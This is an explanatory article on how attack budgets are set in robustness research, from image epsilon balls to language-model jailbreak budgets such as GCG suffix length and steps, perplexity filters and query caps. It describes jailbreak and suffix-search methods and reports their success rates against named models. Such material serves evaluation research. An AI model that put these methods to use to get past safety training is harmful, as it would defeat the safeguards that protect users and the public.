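# How attack budgets are chosen and justified in language model robustness research

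## What is an attack budget, and what did the epsilon ball do for image research?

Robustness research in machine learning studies how models behave when someone chooses inputs to make them fail. Every experiment needs an attack budget, which is a limit on what the attacker may change or use. The budget might limit how much the attacker may alter an image, how many times they may query the model, how much computation the search may use, or how long they may retrain the model. Robustness figures mean little without the budget, because a model that withstands 90% of attacks when each attacker gets ten attempts may withstand almost none when each gets ten thousand.

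Image recognition researchers settled early on one main form of attack budget, the epsilon ball, and largely on one size for each dataset. Language model research has no such standard, and its studies limit attackers in many different ways.

### Attackers, access and success

An attack budget is part of the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would raise or lower the model's error. An attacker with black-box access has neither and works from the model's outputs. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a keynote lecture, pointed out that the term "black box" is used loosely. Some of these attackers can send test inputs and others can't, and some see only the model's answer while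 others also see its probabilities. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so every attacker has white-box access to it.

It also matters who moves first. Goodfellow noted that if the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. Defending becomes extremely difficult when the defender moves first, because the attacker can respond with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against that particular defence.

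Research on attacks against language models mostly studies two kinds. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task.

In image classification, a program decides whether an attack worked by comparing the predicted label with the true one. Free text needs a judge: a person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge considers met within the budget. When the budget counts target calls, each of which is one response generated by the model under attack, the notation ASR@B gives the rate for at most B calls per goal. For N goals,

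$$\text{ASR@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge accepts at least one of the first } B \text{ responses for goal } i].$$

Suppose an attacker pursues 200 goals, meets 30 of them on the first call and has met 120 by the hundredth. Then ASR@1 is 15% and ASR@100 is 60%, for the same attack on the same model. The judge that scores the answers also adds error. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observed that many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when the content is harmless. They also described the extreme case of a defence that looks perfectly safe because it filters its outputs with the same judge that later scores it.

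### The epsilon ball

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers would mislabel pictures after changes too small for people to see. To study the effect, researchers needed to define "small". The epsilon ball around an image x is the set of all images within distance epsilon of it:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change, and p selects which norm is used. With p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance. With p = ∞, the most common choice, it is the largest change to any single pixel value, also called the max norm.

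A digital image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Take a patch of four values and an epsilon of 8:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest change | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 64 | 200 | 3 | | |
| Candidate A | 128 | 56 | 208 | 0 | 8 | 14.2 |
| Candidate B | 120 | 64 | 209 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Candidate A lies inside the max-norm ball even though it changes every pixel, because no pixel changes by more than epsilon. Candidate B lies outside because it changes one pixel by one step more than epsilon, although its straight-line distance from the original is smaller than A's. Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so an epsilon of 8 appears as 8/255, or about 0.031.

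Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why changes of this size can matter so much. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one shifts the total by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The max norm of the change is ε regardless of the image's size, but its effect on the output grows with n. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values an attacker can change.

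The max norm also stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels. Goodfellow illustrated this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. By straight-line distance, a certain 4 and a certain 9 were 2.83 apart, while a 4 and a copy of itself covered in random noise were 4.8 apart. The max norm reversed the order, putting the nearest pair of different digits 0.76 apart and the noisy copy 0.3 from its original.

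The epsilon ball lets researchers measure robustness as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly at every point in the ball around the image. Researchers can't compute this exactly for large networks, so they run attacks inside the ball and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors.

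### Where the usual values came from

Researchers have justified the size of epsilon in more than one way. Goodfellow and colleagues first argued from the precision of the data: an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its output in response to anything smaller. Their best-known example, on ImageNet photographs, used an epsilon of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of the encoding on the network's numerical scale. They used an epsilon as large as 0.25 for MNIST because its pixels mean roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits when values vary within a range of width 0.5.

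Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described the epsilon of that early attack method as small enough to be undetectable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. They set epsilon to 0.3 for MNIST and 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also noted that epsilon has a ceiling, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey.

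The prevailing reason for limiting epsilon was to preserve the image's true class. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) took its thresholds from earlier papers and explained that they should leave the correct label unchanged for every image in the ball. Goodfellow went further and called it a misconception that perturbations must be invisible. He argued that epsilon should be as large as possible without changing the class, because the ball is a way to extend known labels to unlabelled images without paying people to look at them.

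These reasons lead to different numbers. The precision argument supports about 1/255, the threshold for invisibility depends on the viewer and the screen, and perturbations of 0.25 or more could still preserve the class on MNIST. A single convention for all three is unlikely to satisfy any of them exactly, and later measurements support this.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes inside the ball that would make people see a different digit. They made 100 altered MNIST images for each norm they studied and asked groups of people to label them. At an epsilon of 0.3, the human label differed from the original for 21% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 26% of those altered by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. One model had a mathematical guarantee of 87%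 accuracy at 0.4 but agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the handmade images, because it kept the original label, as the guarantee required, when the digit had changed. The distances on Goodfellow's slide also suggest that a ball of this size can contain a change of digit. If a 4 and a 9 are 0.76 apart, the image halfway between them is within 0.4 of both, so a classifier can't keep the correct label everywhere within 0.4 of each digit.

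Tramèr and colleagues also proved that the ball has no simple repair, because building a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance measure always ranked same-class images as closer than different-class ones, one could classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the evidence is thinner but similar. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which their best model failed under attack. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. They estimated that people would classify about 90% of the full attacked set correctly, assuming that people would get right everything the model got right. The estimate is rough because the only viewers were three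 members of the research team and GPT-4. There is also evidence against the claim that changes of this size are undetectable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reported that even simple detection programs caught nearly all the images that a standard attack had altered at 8/255, though detectors of adversarial images have tended to fail against attackers who plan for them.

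### What a shared number made possible

Laboratories that use the same epsilon can compare results, even if the value is imperfect. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, on "fixed budgets": 8/255 in the max norm and 0.5 in straight-line distance for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in the max norm for ImageNet. They tested every entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The leaderboard collected more than 120 evaluations, and the organisers offered over 80 of the models for download.

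The ranking needed more than the ball to be trustworthy, so the organisers also excluded defences that standard attacks do not test well, such as classifiers with random components, and invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks. They had reason to be careful, since earlier studies had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported, largely because the original attacks had searched the ball poorly.

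This arrangement made progress visible. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy at an epsilon of 8 under their strongest white-box attack. The RobustBench leader in 2021 kept 66.56%, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. The comparison is loose because the first figure was measured with different attacks from the later two, but all three allow the same set of perturbations. Researchers still use this convention. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the Bartoldson model as first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust models at the same limits, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) trained and tested at 8/255.

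### The objection from security, and the defence of a toy

Many papers in this tradition cited the danger of attacks on real systems as their motivation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined that claim in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found that well over fifty papers shared one set of rules: the attacker receives a random image, may alter it only within the epsilon ball, and wins if the classifier mislabels it. They knew of no applied work that both modelled the threats to a real system and used these rules to secure it.

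Part of their case was that the norm can be large for changes that people hardly notice, such as shifting a picture sideways by one pixel. If a row of values 0, 0, 255, 255 becomes 0, 0, 0, 255, one pixel's value has changed by the full range, about 32 times the allowance of 8. The ball therefore excludes many changes that people would hardly notice.

Most of Gilmer and colleagues' argument concerned attackers. The favourite example in the literature was a stop sign imperceptibly altered to confuse a self-driving car, and they replied that a vandal could knock the sign over. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but viewers will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the constraints on their inputs, which ranged from making only indistinguishable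 changes, to preserving content, to merely looking unsuspicious, to no constraint at all. They could not find a compelling real case of the first category, which is the closest to the epsilon ball.

They also described an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Training for robustness inside the ball can help this attacker. An ordinarily trained network of the kind Mądry and colleagues used classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their robust version classified 87.3% correctly, so the error rate on these images rose from 4.8% to 12.7%.

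Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored this critique, had helped to introduce the ball and maintained that it had always been a toy problem. In his 2018 lecture he called norm balls the fruit fly of the field, because they were clear and difficult enough to be worth studying but irrelevant to most practical purposes. The hope was that solutions to the toy problem would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues answered that so far they had not, since the best defences optimised the metric directly and did not hold up under other threat models.

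Two later arguments support continuing to study the epsilon ball as a toy problem. First, resistance to tiny changes is necessary but far from sufficient for robustness, so failure inside the ball is informative whatever real attackers do. Second, a problem with exact rules lets researchers tell when they are not making progress. Rando and colleagues noted that even this problem remained largely unsolved after a decade of work, and saw little hope for vaguer problems if well-defined ones remain unsolved. These arguments justify using the ball as a scientific instrument, but they don't justify reading 73.71% as the protection a deployed system would have.

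### Why text has no ball

The epsilon ball is hard to apply to text, partly because words are discrete. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow a gradient through the ball in small steps. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so gradient-based search works much less well on text.

The size of an edit to a text is also a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Changing "now" to "not" in "you should now take the tablets" replaces one letter and reverses the advice, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the sense. Before chatbots, researchers who attacked text classifiers, such as programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, imitated the epsilon ball as closely as they could. They let the attacker swap words for near-synonyms, often capped the share of words replaced, and sometimes used a second model to check that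 the sentence still meant the same. Like the ball, these rules define a neighbourhood around an original text in which its true label should still hold.

Jailbreaks also have no original input that the attacker must stay close to. An image attack needs a bound because its success depends on the starting picture. If the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, the answer "dog" would be correct. A harmful answer, however, is a failure whatever input produced it. Rando and colleagues concluded that no comparably meaningful bound exists for jailbreaks, and observed that researchers almost always let the attacker write anything, including role-play, very long inputs and apparent gibberish. Prompt injections are similarly open-ended. Some studies also let the attacker fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since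 anyone can train a classifier to be wrong, but it makes sense for someone who wants to get harmful information from an open-weight model.

Removing the bound makes it unclear which attacks should count. For example, an attacker who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage he has just supplied learns nothing, but a careless judge would record a success. Rando and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could define toy problems for language models, for example by allowing only a fixed-length prefix, but have mostly preferred to face unbounded attackers directly. Some researchers regard that preference as progress towards real security, though it leaves the field without a common measure.

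### Input constraints and effort limits

Researchers use two kinds of attack budget. An input constraint limits the finished attack, and anyone who has the attack (and the original input, if there is one) can check it. An effort limit restricts the search for the attack, and checking it requires a record of the search, because a jailbreak found on the first attempt looks the same as one found on the ten-thousandth.

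| Family | What the study limits | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Input constraint | Distance from an original | Norm of the change, share of words replaced |
| Input constraint | Length of the text the attacker adds | Tokens (the word fragments a model reads) |
| Input constraint | How natural the text reads | Score from a language model or a human reader |
| Effort limit | Queries | Target calls per goal |
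| Effort limit | Search | Optimisation steps, restarts |
| Effort limit | Computation | FLOPs (floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic) |
| Effort limit | Money and labour | Dollars, hours of human work |
| Effort limit | Fine-tuning | Training steps, number of examples |

Some studies apply a norm to the vectors that represent words inside a language model. This restores a continuous ball, but nobody can type the resulting attacks. Access to the model is a separate consideration, because an attacker who can see gradients is in a very different position from one who can't, even if both have a thousand steps.

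Image research also had effort limits, although it seldom treated them as part of the threat model. A 7-step gradient attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 50.0%, and a 20-step attack within the same ball reduced it to 45.8%. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Mądry and colleagues compared their attacker to the one in cryptography, who is limited to a feasible amount of computation, and conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than theirs. The ball fixed the worst case, but a short search estimated it poorly, so the usual advice was to add iterations until the attack's success rate stopped rising.

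When the attacker may write anything, that worst case is much less informative. Some input probably makes any given model misbehave, so it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to find one. The meaning of a result then depends mostly on the limit set on the attacker's effort, and that limit needs its own justification. Gilmer and colleagues sketched one for images. A social media site might ban a user at the first prohibited upload, so a study of that threat could reasonably allow its attacker very few queries. In their demonstration on an MNIST classifier trained to resist changes inside the epsilon ball, an attacker who drew random lines across the digits needed a median of six queries.

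## How long may an adversarial suffix be, and how natural must the text look?

A jailbreak has no original text to stay close to, but researchers can still limit how much text an attacker adds and set how natural it must look. They often take these limits from the attack they use. The best-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), usually adds 20 tokens to a harmful request. Papers that use it often keep that length but run the search for anywhere from 5 to 500 steps.

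### How GCG searches, and where its settings come from

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, a white-box attack that appends a suffix to the user's request and leaves the request itself unchanged. GCG searches for suffix tokens that make the model likely to open its reply by agreeing to help, since a model that begins that way tends to go on to the harmful content. The search minimizes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening.

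At each step, a gradient calculation estimates which replacement tokens would lower the loss most, and the search keeps the best 256 for each position in the suffix. With 20 positions, that makes 5,120 possible single-token changes. The search picks 512 of them at random, runs the model on each to measure its true loss, and keeps the best one. It measures the loss because gradients are only a rough guide when the input is text. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so the count for one suffix is

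$$500 \text{ steps} \times 512 \text{ candidates per step} = 256{,}000 \text{ candidate evaluations}.$$

In each of these evaluations, the model only scores a fixed opening and generates no response, so none of them is a target call. If the attacker then asks for a single response, the result counts as ASR@1, however many evaluations it took to find the suffix. A universal suffix, meant to work on many requests, takes even more evaluations. Zou and colleagues optimised one over 25 requests, adding them gradually, so each candidate could need up to 25 evaluations and a full run up to 6.4 million.

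Zou and colleagues give no reason in the main text for choosing 20 tokens, 500 steps or 512 candidates. They list these values when describing the baselines, where GCG has the same settings as AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient-guided search. Their results also suggest that 500 steps is not best for every purpose. When they optimised suffixes on open-weight models and sent them to other models, the success rate rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, which they read as a sign of overfitting. They did justify leaving the wording unrestricted, with the usual argument that no prompt should produce harmful content.

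The 20-token limit allows far more suffixes than the search can examine. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ possible suffixes of that length, and a full run examines at most 256,000 of them.

### One name, many budgets

Early papers, such as *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), kept the default settings from Zou and colleagues. Later papers mostly reduced them, usually to save computation. *AttnGCG* (2024) halved the number of candidates and reported no significant loss of performance. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) followed the "classic" method in one experiment but cut the number of iterations to make it feasible. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used 100 steps of 64 candidates under the label "Vanilla GCG". *How Does the Thinking Step Influence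 Model Safety?* (2026) kept the default 500 steps but stopped early once the loss fell to 0.05.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) capped every attack in its comparison at 300 steps, although the defaults for three of them were 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The attacks still differed in effort, because they tried between 8 and 512 candidates at each step.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran 250 steps in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). They said they had adapted their attacks to the available models and computing resources and did not intend to reproduce the original scores. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) allowed at most 10 steps of 128 candidates. An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, used 5 steps of 256 candidates for a universal version of GCG. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend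 Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding et al., 2025) gave GCG a larger budget for testing its models than for training them.

| Study | Steps | Candidates per step | Candidates per suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 500 | 512 | 256,000 |
| *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* | 300 | 512 | 153,600 |
| *AttnGCG* | 500 | 256 | 128,000 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 250 | 512 | 128,000 |
| Fu and colleagues, testing | 500 | 64 | 32,000 |
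| Fu and colleagues, training | 150 | 64 | 9,600 |
| *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* | 100 | 64 | 6,400 |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | 10 | 128 | 1,280 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, appendix | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |

The largest budget is 200 times the smallest. The difference matters most when a paper concludes that a model resists GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family were "genuinely more resistant", since the attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% to the largest. Their search started from 20 exclamation marks and could replace one token per step, so after its 10 steps at least half of the suffix was still exclamation marks. The finding therefore covers only the start of a search, and the gap between the models might close or reverse if the search continued. Ehghaghi and colleagues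 left higher budgets to future work.

A successful attack at this budget is still informative, because a model that fails within 10 steps will not be safe against 500. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the model's safety. GCG reached only a 31% success rate on one version of the Tulu 3 model with these settings, and the original settings might well have raised that figure.

The budget was small because of the computing time required. Running 10 steps on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU for each model and random seed. If the time grew in proportion to the number of candidates, the original settings would take 600 to 2,000 hours.

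*Deep Ignorance* reported that some models of 1.7 billion parameters were "fairly resistant" to universal GCG even after efforts to tune the attack. Each candidate suffix probably took more compute to evaluate than in a single-request attack, because the universal suffix had to work across 32 examples. But the attack's 5 steps could change at most 5 tokens. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), an earlier study that also used universal attacks, listed figures for GCG consistent with 10 to 50 steps of 512 candidates each, or 5,120 to 25,600 candidates in total. The finding of resistance would be stronger if it also held at that budget.

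Some studies save computation by attacking fewer requests. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 40 requests because attacks like GCG take a lot of computation. One of its models had an attack success rate of zero, but zero successes in 40 requests is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

The effect of a smaller budget is hard to infer from published success rates. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama 2-7B in the original paper and 34% in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who ran half as many steps. But the second figure came from a judge that only searched for refusal phrases. For the same attack and model, the rate was 18% under one other judge and 4% under another.

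### Does a longer suffix help the attacker?

A longer suffix gives the attacker more tokens to adjust, but it can also make the prompt harder for the model to interpret. Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes into one and tested the result on commercial models. The success rate rose from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell from 29.1% to 24.2% on GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

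Fu and colleagues studied length more systematically, as part of research on adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks and train the model to refuse them. Doing this with long suffixes takes a lot of compute, so they asked whether training on short ones would be enough. Their main claim is that a model trained on suffixes of length order √M can withstand suffixes of length order M.

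The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. A one-layer linear transformer receives N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker adds M further examples and may move the input vector of each anywhere within an epsilon ball. If training uses M_train such examples and testing uses M_test, the expected squared error under attack is at most

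$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right),$$

where d is the number of dimensions in each input. The last term depends on the fourth power of √M_test / M_train. If the test suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the length used in training leaves the term unchanged.

The result describes how the bound grows, so it does not guarantee that training on 10-token suffixes protects against 100-token ones, or that training on short suffixes works as well as training on long ones. With N fixed, training at the full length M gives a last term of order N²/M², which shrinks as M grows, while training at length √M only keeps that term at order N².

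The proof also assumes that the number of added examples is at most proportional to N, the radius of the ball grows with √d, and the spread of the data stays bounded. Training must start from particular weights and continue indefinitely, minimising an upper bound on the true loss. Fu and colleagues argued that the setting resembles a suffix attack, since replacing a padding token with another token also moves a vector by a fixed distance. One difference is that their attacker aims for any large error, while a jailbreak must produce a specific kind of answer.

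Fu and colleagues trained five chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. They sampled ten responses to each attack and counted a success if any was harmful. For GCG, the correlation between the attack success rate and √M_test / M_train, where M is the suffix length in tokens, exceeded 0.7 on every model. This is evidence that attacks succeed more often with longer test suffixes and less often with longer training suffixes, but it doesn't establish the square root, because other ratios with the same pattern could also correlate well.

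Their results for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, show the pattern most clearly. The figures are GCG success rates in per cent:

| Suffix length in training | 5 tokens in the attack | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 tokens | 11 | 30 | 53 | 67 | 68 |
| 20 tokens | 12 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

Suffix length made almost no difference to the undefended model, which failed nearly every time. It mattered a great deal after training on 5-token suffixes, and training on 20-token suffixes gave protection up to the longest suffix tested.

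However, the search budget stayed the same as the suffixes grew. GCG kept the best 256 replacements at each position, so a 5-token suffix had 1,280 possible changes per step and a 120-token suffix had 30,720. The search tried 64 of them at each step, which is 5% of the options for the short suffix and 0.2% for the long one. Five hundred steps also allow an average of 100 changes per position in the short suffix but only about four in the long one. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) noted that GCG sometimes seems to under-optimise longer suffixes. Long suffixes still broke the model trained against 5-token suffixes, so the attack could still work with this budget, but a longer search might raise the 7% in the bottom row.

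The protection also depended on the type of attack. For two other suffix attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the correlation was statistically significant on only some models. For two more it was mostly absent, which Fu and colleagues attributed to success rates already near zero. They also tried PAIR, which uses no suffix and instead has a second language model rewrite the request in ordinary language. Its success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token ones.

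Later papers can omit these qualifications when they cite the result. Zhang and colleagues cited Fu and colleagues' result as evidence for continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors inside a model, although Fu and colleagues had trained only on suffixes made of actual tokens.

### When the context window is the limit

Some attacks fill the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. Fu and colleagues cited several studies in which more examples made these jailbreaks more effective. The natural limit on the length of such an attack is the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once.

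The model's context window also limits the length of an attack. Researchers don't have to choose this limit for the study, but it can vary with how they run the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack with 20 pairs of harmful questions and answers while running Llama 2 and Vicuna with a window of 2,048 tokens. That leaves at most about 100 tokens for each pair, and fewer once the request and the reply are counted. The attack never succeeded against Llama 2 and succeeded on 40% to 44% of requests to Vicuna under two of the three judges. Neither rate is strong evidence of what the attack could do with a window a hundred times as large.

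The square-root result does not cover these attacks, because Fu and colleagues assumed that the adversarial part is not so long that the model "forgets" the original prompt. An attacker who fills a large context window with examples can easily break that assumption. A larger window also gives the attacker a larger budget.

### How natural must the text look?

A GCG suffix usually looks like gibberish, so a provider could try to block it by rejecting unnatural text. The standard measure of unnaturalness is perplexity, which describes how poorly a language model predicts the text. It is the geometric mean of the inverse of the probability the model gave to each token. If a text had two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/50, its perplexity would be the square root of 2 × 50, or 10. Random tokens have higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

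Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) used N-gram perplexity as an attack budget in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They wanted a common limit for attacks that range from gibberish to plausible human messages. Under their threat model, an attack counts only if its text would pass a perplexity filter.

Their filter uses an n-gram model, which predicts a token from the few tokens before it by counting how often the sequence occurs in a large body of text. They chose bigrams, or pairs of tokens, and counted them in a collection of one trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The estimated probability that token w follows token v is

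$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{\text{number of times } v \text{ is followed by } w}{\text{number of times } v \text{ occurs}}.$$

They added one to each count so that a pair missing from the collection would not have a probability of zero. The filter then slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and calculates the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it:

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

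The attack fails if the perplexity of any window reaches 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose that threshold so that 99.9% of natural text in a held-out sample would pass, and 99.9% of prompts in a separate collection of instructions also passed. Unlike GCG's 20-token suffix length, this limit has a stated reason that a provider would recognise, which is that it would mistakenly block only about one ordinary prompt in a thousand.

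Boreiko and colleagues chose bigram counts over a neural language model, even though a neural model would judge fluency better. Perplexity from a neural model depends on the model used, so results are not comparable across targets, and an attacker can fool the neural model. The bigram model is the same for every target and needs only a table lookup, and anyone can see which bigram caused a rejection. They also worried that a computationally heavy filter would slow the attacker's search and make a model look robust merely because testing it takes too much compute.

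The filter stops ordinary GCG suffixes, so a fair test has to let the attacks adapt. Boreiko and colleagues modified five attacks to search only among texts that pass. They ran each version against ten models, and also recorded the computation in FLOPs. The average success rates were:

| Attack | How it works | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search for a suffix inside a written template | 89% | 82% |
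| GCG | Gradient-guided search for a suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search over prompts | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Beam search for a suffix | 10% | 10% |

The losses were modest, though larger on some models. Against Llama 2-7B, PRS fell from 82% to 63% and GCG from 36% to 24%. But the adapted PRS still far outperformed the attacks designed to produce fluent text. A study that tested the filter only against unmodified suffixes would have greatly overestimated how well it works.

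The losses are small partly because the threshold is high. A model that guessed uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, which is still below the threshold. The geometric mean also lets common pairs offset rare ones. If three of the seven pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a billion and the other four each have a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10 to the power 31/7, or about 27,000, so the window passes. A lower threshold would exclude such text, but it would also reject more of the ordinary prompts.

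The filter also can't stop attacks that are already fluent. PAIR succeeded on 51% of requests to Starling-7B with or without the filter. A bigram model looks only at neighbouring tokens, so it can't detect what a sentence means, and a harmful request in plain English passes easily. Any useful budget for an attacker who writes ordinary prose has to limit something other than the text, such as the number of attempts.

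## How many queries is an attacker allowed?

Researchers can cap the number of attempts even when an attacker may write anything. Published caps range from one response per goal to 10,000 or more, and most researchers give little reason for the number they chose. The choice matters because a model's responses vary, so an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get a harmful one by chance.

### From one response to ten thousand

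In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attack success rate with no stated budget meant one attempt per request. Most automated attacks make more attempts. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR, which has a second language model rewrite the request. The "twenty" in the title is how many queries the attack often needs. They allowed it up to 90, in 30 parallel attempts of up to three rounds each.

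Their averages also include only the successes. PAIR averaged 56 queries per success on Llama 2, but it succeeded on only 4 of 100 requests. If each of the 96 failures used all 90 queries, the attack used about 2,200 queries in total for every success. On Vicuna, where PAIR succeeded on 88 requests and averaged 10 queries per success, the same calculation gives 22.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 19 attacks with limits of 5 to 80 queries, depending on the type of attack. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 100 queries, and *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) allowed 2,000.

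*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) has the best-known large budget. Its attack makes random changes to a request, such as altering the capitalisation, and sends new versions until one works. The paper allowed 10,000 versions of each text request and 7,200 of each image or audio request. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of requests when asked once in the original wording. The attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 altered versions and 78% with 10,000. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) also used 10,000 altered prompts to study how success grows with the number of attempts.

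| Study | Target calls allowed per goal | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and Han | 5, 15, 36 or 80 | API cost and risk of detection |
| Chao and colleagues | 90 | Many short runs worked well |
| He and colleagues | 100, or 20 in tests on newer models | Providers restrict access |
| Feng and colleagues | 1,000, estimated from 10,000 responses | Accurate measurement |
| Kaneko and Baldwin | 2,000 | None stated with the setting |
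| Hughes and colleagues | 10,000 for text, 7,200 for images and audio | None stated with the setting |
| Biroli | 10,000 altered prompts, or 100 with 300 responses each | The researcher's computing limits |

### What the count includes

When a provider returns several responses to a single API request, He and colleagues count each one as a target call. They count calls to the attacker's own model separately. Each round of PAIR uses one call to the attacker model, one to the target and one to the judge, so its 90 target calls can come with 180 other calls. Best-of-N needs no attacker model but still needs a judge for every response.

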